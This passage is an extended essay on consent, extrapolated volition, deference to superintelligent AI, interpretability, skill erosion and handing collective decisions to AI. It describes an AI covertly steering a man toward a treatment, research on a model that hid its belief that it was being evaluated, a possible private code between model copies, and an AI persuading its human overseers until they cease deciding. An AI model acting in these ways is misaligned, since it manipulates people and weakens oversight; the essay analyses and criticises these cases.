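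Eddy Nahmias suggests that people also excuse Plum because they expect the neuroscientists to try harder if he turns out to be kinder, much as the AI pushed harder when the man cared less. Pereboom replies with a case in which the neuroscientists can induce at most 15 units of selfishness, which they calculate is just enough to make Plum decide on murder. If Plum had just heard that a journal had accepted his paper, he would have needed 16, and White would have lived. Pereboom still thinks Plum isn't responsible, because the neuroscientists calculated correctly that 15 would be enough.

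Pereboom doesn't claim that compatibilists who feel differently are irrational. His argument depends on intuitions about the cases, and he has adjusted the cases in reply to critics. One difficulty is that if the neuroscientists controlled Plum constantly, he might not count as an agent, and his case would tell us little about people who are. Matheson's *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (2015) argues that the original argument withstands its critics, so Pereboom didn't need to weaken it.

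We can decide whether the man has consented to his treatment without settling this dispute. Pereboom is asking whether Plum deserves blame, and consent depends on something else. De Marco and Cyr report that John Martin Fischer thinks our intuitions about such cases are about autonomy rather than responsibility, and that responsibility doesn't require autonomy. If he is right, a man could be responsible for a choice that wasn't fully autonomous.

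Consent also depends on what the other party did. Suppose a company's AI spends three months arranging the man's encounters so that he asks for the company's treatment, and the company doesn't tell him. He would reasonably expect to be told, and knowing might well change his mind. On Millum and Bromwich's account, the company has invalidated his consent by hiding what its AI did, whether or not determinism is true.

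A variation on Sally's case supports keeping the two questions apart. In De Marco and Cyr's version, an electromagnetic storm, rather than a team of psychologists, changes a woman called Natalie in the same way. Many people will still doubt that she is responsible for the killing that follows. But a surgeon who asked her that morning for permission to operate on her knee would have had nothing to do with the change. If he knew about the storm, he might have good reason to wait, but he wouldn't have controlled her answer.

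### What someone would have agreed to

If a superintelligence could predict that the man would agree after enough thought, it might go ahead without trying to persuade him.

The best-known proposal to rely on what people would want is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts. He extends this idea to humanity, proposing that a superintelligence act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had developed further together. It should act only where their wishes would agree, and leave options open where they wouldn't.

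Yudkowsky saw that some extrapolations are much riskier than others. He calls the gap between a person and her extrapolated volition *distance*. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone explained, so the distance is short. It would be medium if he needed long education and argument to accept the result, and long if the result made no sense to him at all. Yudkowsky also considers *spread*, which is how unpredictable the result is, and *muddle*, which is how far it contradicts itself. When these make the outcome too chaotic, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

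He gives a "no" more weight than a "yes". Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not encouraging them to fill their lives with cheesecake. Medical ethics has a similar asymmetry, since a confused patient's refusal can bind a doctor even when the patient's agreement wouldn't authorise anything.

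The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, and that he thought he had confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a good place to live. People still discuss it because nobody has an easy way to say what a superintelligence should do for people who disagree and don't fully know what they want.

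The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that a person may have many idealised selves who want different things. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist might consider it brainwashing before she reads it and a revelation afterwards. We can't say what her ideal self values without deciding whether that self has read the book. Even if she eventually reads everything, the order could affect what she ends up valuing.

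She might try to choose the idealisation that her ideal self would choose, but that is circular. Carlsmith points out that a brainwashed person can sincerely endorse the process that brainwashed her, so a person's approval of the process that produced her isn't enough to justify it. Nesov's test has this problem too, because it uses the decisions within the histories to determine which histories count.

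Suppose the man takes the treatment in 90 per cent of the histories in which he volunteers at a homeless shelter, and in 30 per cent of the others. If *p* is the share of histories that include the shelter, he takes it in

0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.6*p*

of them all. This is more than half if *p* is above one third. With the shelter in 20 per cent of the histories, he takes the treatment in 42 per cent of them and we conclude that he would refuse. With the shelter in half, he takes it in 60 per cent and we conclude that he would agree. Nobody has manipulated him in any of these histories. Whoever decides how common shelters are has decided the answer.

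Sometimes the choice of idealisation won't matter. Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure he shouldn't. He suggests treating idealised selves as advisers whose advice a person can reject. The man could learn a lot from hearing that most versions of him would regret the treatment.

A man hasn't agreed to a permanent change just because an AI predicts that he would. If your neighbour takes your car without asking, you have a complaint even if you would have lent it to him. Doctors rely on what an unconscious patient would want only because they can't ask her. An AI that could predict the man's choices almost perfectly could also ask him, with very little effort. If it treated a million people because it predicted, with 99 per cent accuracy, that they would agree, it would permanently change about 10,000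 who would have refused.

Yudkowsky is firm on this point when people deal with one another. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He is less firm about AI, and doesn't think a genie would help Fred by warning him about a deadly wish and then granting it anyway. But a genie can refuse a wish without doing anything else to Fred, and refusing his request is much easier to defend than changing him when he hasn't asked for it.

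### What people can't delegate

Nesov wrote his first post largely in response to interviews about Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), which raises a related problem. Bostrom imagines a world where superintelligence has gone well and nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that this goes well beyond losing one's job. Tiny robots could exercise your body while you slept, and an AI could edit your brain so that you knew French without studying it.

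Some activities would survive because doing them yourself is part of the point. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom gives the example of golf, in which carrying the ball to the hole doesn't achieve your goal. He calls such self-imposed goals artificial purposes, and thinks other people can give us more natural purposes. If your friend wants you to do something yourself, you can't satisfy her by sending a machine, and a community that built robots to perform its rituals wouldn't have kept its traditions. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), he suggests that people may still want human priests and politicians, even if a machine could do everything they do.

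Parenting is a harder case. Bostrom tells Bi that replacing a parent with a better robot would lose the value of continuing an existing relationship, even if nobody noticed the swap. But according to Arena Magazine, the book finds that much of what we value in such activities depends on being useful. If an AI nanny would raise a child better, a father who insists on doing it all himself may be putting his own sense of purpose before his daughter's welfare.

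Perfect prediction could also spoil some of these activities. *Book Review*, an essay on Bostrom's book from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical computer that calculates exactly how much anyone will be able to lift after a year of ideal training. It's hard to see why anyone would then watch a weightlifting competition, since people watch partly to find out who will win. Prediction seems to do less harm to decisions about one's own life. A bride's vow still matters as much when all her guests knew she would make it.

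A superintelligence can't consent for us, just as it can't make the vow for us. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in these terms, but his examples suggest why. Consent gives permission, and a person's permission has to come from her. If the only purpose of consent were to get good outcomes, an AI with better judgement could take it over, as it might take over her investments. She can appoint someone to act for her, perhaps even an AI, but she would have to make the appointment herself. An AI couldn't make it for her just because it predicted that she would.

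Even when a choice is clearly someone's own, other people can be unsure what they owe her. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where a person could climb Everest with no machines to save her. *Book Review* asks what should happen if she falls into a crevasse and begs for rescue. She could agree on a safe word beforehand, but some climbers might want a zone without one, because the climb wouldn't count for them if they could call for help. The reviewer leaves open whether such a zone should be legal.

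### The permanent treatment

Unlike the climber, the man who wants to care more about strangers probably won't call for help later. He can't correct course once the treatment has worked, so any protection has to come before he takes it.

An AI does the patient no harm by privately predicting that he will say yes. It may even help him by telling him how many of his possible selves would regret the treatment and how it chose those selves, provided he doesn't simply obey. But whatever it predicts, the clinic must still ask him, and a refusal should settle the matter.

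Arranged circumstances are harder to guard against. An AI that ran a city would influence a patient whenever it changed a bus timetable, and he couldn't ask it to stop influencing him altogether. He can reasonably demand that it not keep adjusting his circumstances until he gives a particular answer. His clinic should also tell him about anything its AI did to interest him in a treatment. He could then spend time away from the system before deciding, though if a superintelligence had thoroughly arranged the world, there might be no place outside its influence.

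A person steered this way couldn't detect it from his own experience, since every step would feel like his own reasoning. Inspectors might detect it by comparing many people. They could record how much each person cared about strangers before any contact with the AI, then see who later asked for the treatment. If people who first scored 2 asked as often as those who scored 7, the inspectors would have reason to suspect that the AI had steered the low scorers more. But the treatment might appeal equally to both groups, so the inspectors would also need to offer it to similar people whom the AI had left alone.

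## Taking part in a world that humans cannot fully understand

Inspectors could check whether an AI had steered people towards a treatment, because everyone involved would know what the treatment was. But a superintelligence might also come up with possibilities that nobody has the concepts to describe, so people wouldn't know there was anything to ask about. This is a different problem from not knowing enough. The woman considering a memory implant can't tell what near-perfect recall will do to her marriage, but she can ask about it because she knows what memory and marriage are.

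### Ants instructing humans

Nobody can give an example of a possibility beyond human concepts, because anyone who could describe it would already have the concepts. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer therefore uses an analogy. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what the ants want, as the ants understand it. He assumes that each way of doing this is technically feasible and asks whether the ants should be pleased with the result.

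He tells the story through seven invented memoirs by humans who serve ants. In the first, they build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, which are things an ant can want. They never study disease, because no ant could have asked them to. When an epidemic comes, they carry on building bridges while the colonies collapse. The later memoirs change the terms:

| What the humans may do | What happens |
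|---|---|
| Only tasks that ants understand | Nobody studies disease, and colonies die |
| Whatever earns them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies to spear them |
| Study the world in their spare time, but help the ants only as before | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
| Tell the ants what they learn, but not act | The ants can use directions to food, but not an explanation of infection |
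| Act on what they learn, but only in ways ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves anthills and other sacred things unchanged | They put other planets to work defending the ants, who never leave Earth |
| Whatever they think the ants would want if they understood | A divided council sends some ants off at close to the speed of light |

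Some of these arrangements resemble real proposals for AI. The humans who may only pass on information are like an AI that only answers questions. The council is like an AI that tries to learn what people want by watching how they behave.

If the ants' concepts limit what the humans may do, the ants lose most of what the humans could have achieved for them, but without that limit the ants have little influence on the outcome. Conitzer doubts that the question of what ants would want from space travel has an answer, because they would have to be different creatures to comprehend it. If the council gave up and simply maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for ants.

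People instructing a superintelligence would face a similar choice. They could tell it to cure diseases and leave certain things alone, and it might do so very well. But they would have to either go without anything they couldn't name or trust its judgement. Conitzer allows that people might settle for going without, as long as they admit what they are giving up. However, they could also lose things they already care about, just as the ants who went without an antifungal lost their colonies as well as some benefits they had never heard of.

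Trusting the AI's judgement would be more comfortable if moral realism were true, that is, if there were facts about right and wrong to discover. Conitzer thinks a superintelligence would probably be better than us at finding them. But he asks whether people would accept its answer if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards. Even if the AI were correct, people would have had no part in the decision.

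*What Success Might Look Like*, an online essay, is more hopeful. It describes how a human could be in charge of a vastly more intelligent entity, assuming people have solved various technical and political problems. Conitzer also assumes away the technical problems, so better engineering alone wouldn't answer his worry.

### What people have that ants lack

The analogy may fail because humans have language and can learn new concepts. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will be smarter than us at everything, but not by much. It might understand each subject about as well as a gifted person could after a lifetime of study, or as a few generations could by working together. In that case, people could still contribute to decisions, given enough time and help.

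He sees little reason to think that intelligence stops just above our level, given how recently humans appeared. He takes more seriously the idea that language and culture will keep extending what people can understand. But this would be enough only if nothing important lay permanently beyond human understanding. He cites quantum physics as evidence to the contrary, since people still have trouble grasping it intuitively after a century.

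Quantum physics also supports the view that people can deal with things they don't fully understand. Physicists use it to make accurate predictions and engineers use it to build lasers, whether or not they find it intuitive, and a patient can decide about laser eye surgery without knowing any of it. People, unlike ants, have very general concepts, such as death, cause, risk and "something we don't understand yet", that let them deal with things they can't explain. A villager in 1750 knew nothing about bacteria, so she would not have known why handwashing works. She could still have understood the claim that fewer mothers would die if midwives washed their hands, and she could have doubted it, tried it and counted the deaths.

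This works only if people have words for the effects that matter. Uploading is a difficult case because nobody can tell the customer whether she will survive it. A superintelligence might offer changes that raise many such questions, some in terms nobody has learned yet. A list of effects in familiar words could be accurate but still omit what people would have cared about most.

Learning also takes time. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that developers can change an AI model in days, while people need weeks, months or years to learn new skills, pass laws and adjust their customs. Suppose an AI produces one important new concept a month, and a team of teachers and officials needs five years to absorb each one. In ten years, twenty teams working in parallel would absorb 40 concepts, while the AI would produce 120.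 People would fall further behind even if they were able to learn any one of the concepts. So whether we end up like the ants depends partly on the pace of change, which people may be able to limit.

Conitzer leaves out the possibility that people enhance their own minds to keep up. Enhancement might give them the concepts they lack, but they would have to agree to it before they had those concepts. He doesn't dismiss current research on aligning AI. Much of it may suit systems that have no concepts beyond ours but are dangerous because they are faster than people or better at engineering.

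### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematicians have already had to deal with important results from AI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example because it is so long. Some other results from the autumn of 2026 better show what people can still do.

On 24 November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The conjecture was that you can always get from one corner of a polytope to another along a number of edges that is at most some polynomial in the number of dimensions and sides. The mathematician Gil Kalai had run an online collaboration in 2010 to settle the question. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) writes that he heard the news from a colleague, Jesus De Loera, whose email started a discussion among experts. De Loera is planning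 an online seminar to study this and related results.

Sophie Huiberts, who studies the algorithms affected by the result, accepted it without reading the proof. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, she explains that she believes it because it has a certificate from Lean, the proof-checking language. She could then work out what it meant for her field. The simplex method is a standard way of finding the best solution to problems with many constraints. Its textbook form moves from corner to corner of a polytope, so the disproof means that no version of the textbook method can be fast in every case. Huiberts adds that this has limited practical relevance, because real software uses many tricks that the textbook leaves out. She and her colleagues had already shown that the method is fast with one of these tricks, and the disproof let her conclude that the trick provably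 speeds it up.

She therefore built on the result without following the proof, but she couldn't apply ideas from the proof to other problems.

Bill Gasarch's account of a different result shows what people can learn from following a proof beyond whether the result is correct. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of an infinite sheet of paper so that no two points exactly one centimetre apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that the answer was at least four and at most seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the lower figure to five using a network of 1,581 points, and in 2026 OpenAI raised it to six. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, Gasarch (2026) says he at first assumed that the AI had searched for a bigger network. It had instead shown that if five colours were enough, they would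 also be enough for a certain well-behaved kind of colouring, and then that no such colouring exists. Gasarch would have known from the certificate alone that the answer was right, but not that the approach was new.

The computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song both understood an AI's work and added to it. On 23 November they published a fast algorithm for finding the shortest set of links that connects all the points in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson quotes them in a November 2026 blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their part was to verify the algorithm, simplify it and make it clearer. By the end of the month, another paper on network algorithms, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), had cited theirs. OpenAI's models had also helped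 with some of that paper's proofs, so it is hard to say how much of this further work was human.

Mathematicians can therefore take part by knowing that a result is correct, following why it is correct, or building on it. Huiberts and Gasarch were also judging what the results were good for, which no certificate can establish. But both are experts who already knew the concepts used to state the results. The Hirsch disproof answers a question that people had asked in terms they had chosen, whereas Conitzer's ants couldn't have asked about the fungus.

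### Choices without a proof checker

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a particular statement. People still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. For the Hirsch conjecture, they only have to check a few definitions that experts have used for years. Experts can agree on the question before anyone sees the answer, and they can rely on the answer however long the proof is.

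People have no such agreed statement of what would make a memory implant good for someone, or a new way of bringing up children an improvement. Even if they agreed on what should count, they would have to wait years for the evidence, which would concern other people in different circumstances. A mathematician can also run a proof through the checker again, but a man who takes a permanent treatment to care more about strangers can't go back and live the same years without it for comparison. The treatment even changes how he would judge the result, whereas a proof has no effect on the software that checks it.

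People can still check some parts of these choices. Engineers may be able to prove that an implant's controller never sends more than a set amount of current, and a trial can show how often the surgery causes infections. An AI that recommends the implant could list the claims people can verify separately from those they can't, and the woman could then see that nothing on the first list is about her marriage. But people might give more weight to the first list because it is more certain, even though an implant could pass every engineering test and still be a bad idea.

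### When it is reasonable to defer

People defer when they act on another's judgement without being able to check the reasons. They often do this with doctors, pilots and accountants, and it can be sensible. Deferring is more reasonable when the adviser has a good track record, when others can check its work independently, when its explanations can be tested, and when people can stop relying on it.

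Even a perfect track record can leave a substantial risk if mistakes are serious. Suppose experts have checked 300 pieces of an AI's advice and found no mistakes. Its true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, because an AI with that error rate would get through 300 cases without a mistake about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If 10,000 people then took permanent treatments on its advice, about 100 of them might be harmed. The record also has to come from questions similar to those the AI will be asked. Solving many famous problems in mathematics shows that an AI is good at questions with checkable answers, but it is weaker evidence that the AI gives good advice on how to live.

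Checks are useful only if the checker would make different mistakes. Two AI systems that learned from much the same data may agree because they share an error. At least for now, human checkers have the advantage of having learned differently.

People can test an explanation if it predicts something they can observe before they commit to acting on it. The villager could judge handwashing without understanding the theory behind it, by comparing midwives who washed their hands with those who didn't. Similarly, an AI that proposes a new way of running hospitals could predict how infections, costs and complaints would change in three towns within a year. If its predictions failed, people would have a reason to reject the proposal, even if they couldn't say where the AI's reasoning went wrong. Even if the predictions came true, the plan could have effects that nobody had thought to measure.

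The power to withdraw limits the damage when the other conditions turn out to be weaker than people thought. It can also keep an arrangement legitimate. Trivedi and colleagues argue that coordination between people and AI lasts only while those involved continue to accept it, and that it loses legitimacy when their channels for taking part stop working. But people can withdraw only if they have an alternative. For example, a hospital that lets an AI set every dose can stop only if its pharmacists can still calculate doses themselves.

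Not every decision needs all four. Letting an AI choose a film, for example, needs fewer safeguards because a bad choice does little harm. Decisions are more difficult when people lack the concepts to understand an option. The AI's track record would come from other kinds of question, only another AI could check its reasoning, and people wouldn't know which predictions to ask for, so they would have to rely mostly on being able to stop. It would therefore be reasonable to refuse such an option if it were permanent or affected everyone at once, and to be more open to one that a few volunteers could try and then reverse.

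### Looking inside the AI

Another way to check an AI's advice would be to examine how the AI reached it. Researchers in *interpretability* try to explain what happens inside AI models, which consist of very long lists of numbers that the models' makers can't understand just by reading.

Interpretability researchers have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was moving away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how models work, which had proved difficult. It would concentrate on safety work likely to be useful within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and co-authors, describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

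One reason for the change at Anthropic is that looking inside models is becoming more urgent. People can often follow a model's thinking by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so the written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

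*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer method that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. The researchers trained two copies of a model together. One copy receives a snapshot of the numbers inside the original model and describes them in words. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped the researchers find cases where the model believed it was being evaluated and didn't mention it. Such cases are also a reason to be careful with track records, since a model might behave differently when it thinks nobody is testing it.

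The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the two copies could in principle settle on wording that works as a private code and misleads human readers. The researchers therefore confirmed their main findings by other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

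Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, is more optimistic about understanding models in detail. Many researchers had concluded that a single neuron, one of the small units that make up a model, often mixes unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that they misread the early evidence and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, it removes a major obstacle, though understanding individual neurons may not be enough to understand how the whole model works.

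None of these methods was designed for concepts that humans lack. If a superintelligence had such a concept, an English translation could only approximate it with the nearest human words. The method with two copies might at least show people that they had missed something, because the reconstruction would be poor.

### Whether reliance wears away judgement

Independent checks and the power to withdraw depend on people who can still do the work themselves. Some of the most direct evidence on whether using AI weakens that ability comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

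In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

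This is a large fall for such a short time, but nobody assigned the examinations at random. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or something else may have changed between the two periods. This was the only study the review found with direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 didn't find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

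| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning, but three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the figures are roughly compatible with anything from a fall to 23 per cent to a rise to 31 per cent, so the trial can't exclude a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The two studies also differ because the Norwegians had stopped using the AI by the end, while the Polish centres still used it routinely. Doctors who expect help with some patients may look less carefully at the others.

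Experiments can test this more directly, though on simpler tasks. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Some of them may have asked because they were already struggling, which would make the help look more harmful than it was. The researchers link the weaker results to help that replaced people's own reasoning. They measured only short-term learning.

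Programmers may also learn less when AI does their practice for them. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't stop people using AI, so users can submit good work without having learned to produce it. Yao therefore checked which users got into two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results fit the idea that people who use AI to practise better get into these contests, while those who use it instead of practising don't. Yao didn't assign people to either habit, so the two groups may have differed in talent or ambition from the start.

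Many professionals feel that AI has extended what they can do. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports on a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, in which 36.9 per cent described taking on work that had previously been beyond them. Some said they had also learned new skills. But the AI could supply skill faster than it could reliably judge its own work, so the developers still had to judge that work themselves, which is probably hardest for people working beyond their previous ability.

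People can also keep their skill but become worse at catching an AI's mistakes. Trivedi and colleagues imagine junior radiologists who learn from images that an AI has already marked, and so learn to find what the AI finds. Suppose there are 10,000 polyps and the AI finds 9,500. A doctor who trained without AI finds 80 per cent of all polyps, including 80 per cent of the 500 the AI misses, so she and the AI together miss only 100. A doctor who learned from the AI's markings also finds 80 per cent of all polyps, and would get the same score on an ordinary test without AI. But he finds only 100 of the 500 the AI misses, so he and the AI together miss 400.

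A hospital that wants doctors to catch its AI's mistakes should therefore test them on cases the AI gets wrong. It could also have them do some examinations unaided to stay in practice, but the Norwegian figures suggest that they would then miss some patients' polyps, since the inexperienced doctors found more with help. Using recordings of old examinations would avoid this harm, provided the hospital keeps the ones in which the AI missed something.

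## Handing collective decisions to AI

A hospital's managers can make sure its doctors keep practicing their skills, but nobody manages a whole society in that way. People could lose their say over society without anyone deciding that they should, or they could deliberately hand it over to AI.

### Losing influence without a decision

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe the first route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, each firm or ministry has a reason to use it, and people lose bargaining power even if no AI rebels. The losses can also reinforce one another. A company that no longer needs workers can lobby for laws that suit it, and a state that gets most of its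 revenue from such companies has less reason to refuse.

Suppose a government collects 100 billion a month, 70 billion of it from taxes on wages. A month-long general strike could cost it most of that 70 billion, so it has to listen to the strikers. If AI later does most of the work and wage taxes bring in only 7 billion a month, people can still strike, but the government can afford to ignore them.

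History gives some reason to doubt that things would go this way. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) points out that Marx also projected the trends of his time forward and predicted a crisis. Wages are now far higher than in his day, inequality is lower, and more people share political power. The liberal institutions that helped produce industrial growth also built the welfare state, in ways nobody could have predicted in detail.

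But the factory owners of Marx's time needed workers, which allowed workers to organise, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. People could still vote to tax AI companies and share out the money, but it is unclear whether the vote would be enough by itself. The evidence from oil-producing countries is mixed. Several governments that live on oil revenue give their citizens little say, while Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that people should strengthen their institutions before government revenue stops depending on citizens.

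People might lose influence to other people as well as to AI. *Liberty by Design* warns that if a government automates its army and executive branch without strengthening the checks on them, its leaders could become so powerful that citizens never regain their freedom.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) thinks a gradual loss of human control could be good. The writer's guest post for the research organisation Forethought, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, compares this loss to the way each generation takes over from the last without a formal transfer of power. However, most of the older generation have retired or died by then, whereas AI could take power from adults who still want it. Bentham's Bulldog adds that even a gradual process would include some distinct steps, such as giving AIs control of the legal system. People could still refuse at those points.

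### Trusting an AI and letting it decide

Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes two kinds of handoff that people tend to confuse. In a *trust-handoff*, people rely on AIs that could betray them and get away with it. In a *decision-handoff*, AIs make the decisions in practice, even if a human formally approves them. A programmer who lets an AI write code in which it could hide security flaws has handed over some trust. If he accepts every design choice it suggests, he has also handed over decisions.

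The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo takes his example of a large handoff of decisions to AI from an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. By July 2028 in that scenario, an American superintelligence officially obeys a human committee. It negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the committee approves. Whenever the committee members objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why they were wrong, and they came to agree. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king who trusts his vizier to manage the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier.

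The comparison suggests measuring who is deciding by how often each side changes its position when they disagree. Suppose the committee initially disagrees with 100 of the AI's proposals. If the AI changes its plans in 60 of those cases, the members' views affect what the government does. If it instead persuades the members in 98, someone could predict almost everything the government does without knowing what they think. This measures the committee's agency, not how well the country is governed, since the AI may have been right all 98 times.

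Kokotajlo thinks powerful people will probably trust AIs too early and let them make decisions too late. AIs might become able to seize control while humans still insist on approving every step, which would mostly slow things down. He also sees a good reason for a period in which humans trust AIs but keep making the decisions. A board might trust a candidate for chief executive never to lie or disobey and still not hire her, because it dislikes the direction in which she would take the organisation.

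One reader finds the idea of handing over trust hard to define. A country's workers could together seize the shareholders' property, but we don't usually say that the shareholders have handed them trust. This reader would rather ask how much oversight there is, and whether power lies with one AI or with many competing ones. Kokotajlo likes the analogy and says it leaves him somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms. Another reader suggests adding an *epistemic handoff*, in which a president makes every decision herself but relies on an AI's briefings. Voters could be in the same position if they learned most of what they knew about an AI government from the AI.

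### The case for handover

Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs could make better decisions than people because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster. Some future threats might require a response within seconds, and no parliament could act that quickly. The AIs should also be *reflective*, meaning that they think carefully about ethics and change their values when they find good reasons to. Most past societies did things we now find appalling, so Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be terrible to lock in today's values.

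Other writers find the idea attractive for different reasons. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* quotes Dean Ball, who calls the state a tragic necessity and thinks AI may one day perform enough of its core functions to allow new kinds of civilisation. Ball says this intrigues him as a classical liberal and frightens him as a conservative. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Against Against Handover* describes several forms a handover could take. In the fifth, called "God", people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

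Defenders of handing collective decisions to AI have to explain why people should accept losing their say. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand power to representatives, that children can't vote, and that nobody asks people who know nothing about cancer to help choose which treatments to develop. Democracy may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions.

These comparisons leave out important differences. Representatives face another election, and children grow up and get the vote. Experts develop cancer treatments without asking the public, but a patient can refuse the treatment, so the cancer example supports letting AI design policies more than letting AI impose them.

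Bentham's Bulldog also argues for handover on the grounds that humans might treat digital minds cruelly, and that a vast number of these minds may one day exist. Bostrom has estimated that there could be a quadrillion for every human, though Bentham's Bulldog says not to take the figure literally. If a handover improved each digital mind's chance of a decent life by only one in a million, then on average about a billion more of them would have decent lives for every human who lost a vote (10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁹). The calculation would favour handover even if every living person voted against it. This gives people a reason to protect digital minds, but it doesn't show that anyone has authorised an AI to rule.

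Bentham's Bulldog also suggests giving AIs political rights, so that they come to make nearly all decisions simply because there are so many of them. This would extend a liberal tradition of giving rights to those who lacked them, but past extensions of the vote didn't let anyone manufacture voters. In a country of 40 million voters, a company could win every election by running 50 million copies of a model that agreed with it.

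### The case against

In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes moving to San Francisco and meeting someone at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't want this, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or what part most people's consent to AI rule would play. She also wonders how people could establish that an AI was benevolent.

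In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) argues that a person, a group or an AI is best understood as a coalition of competing wills. He therefore thinks that no single will can stand for everyone, and that nobody has a coherent extrapolated volition for an AI to act on. If an AI settled every conflict permanently, some people would lose permanently, and in his view they would be right to reject this. He writes "I do not consent," partly with his soon-to-be-born daughter in mind.

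Zhou also values effort. He is proud of the writing style he spent years developing, which is now distinctive enough that Claude can identify him from ten or twelve messages. He wants a future in which people can perfect themselves, without AI solving all their problems for them. Even if a kind AI left people free to write, as a defender of handover could argue it would, Zhou would still object to living in a society whose direction he and others no longer helped decide.

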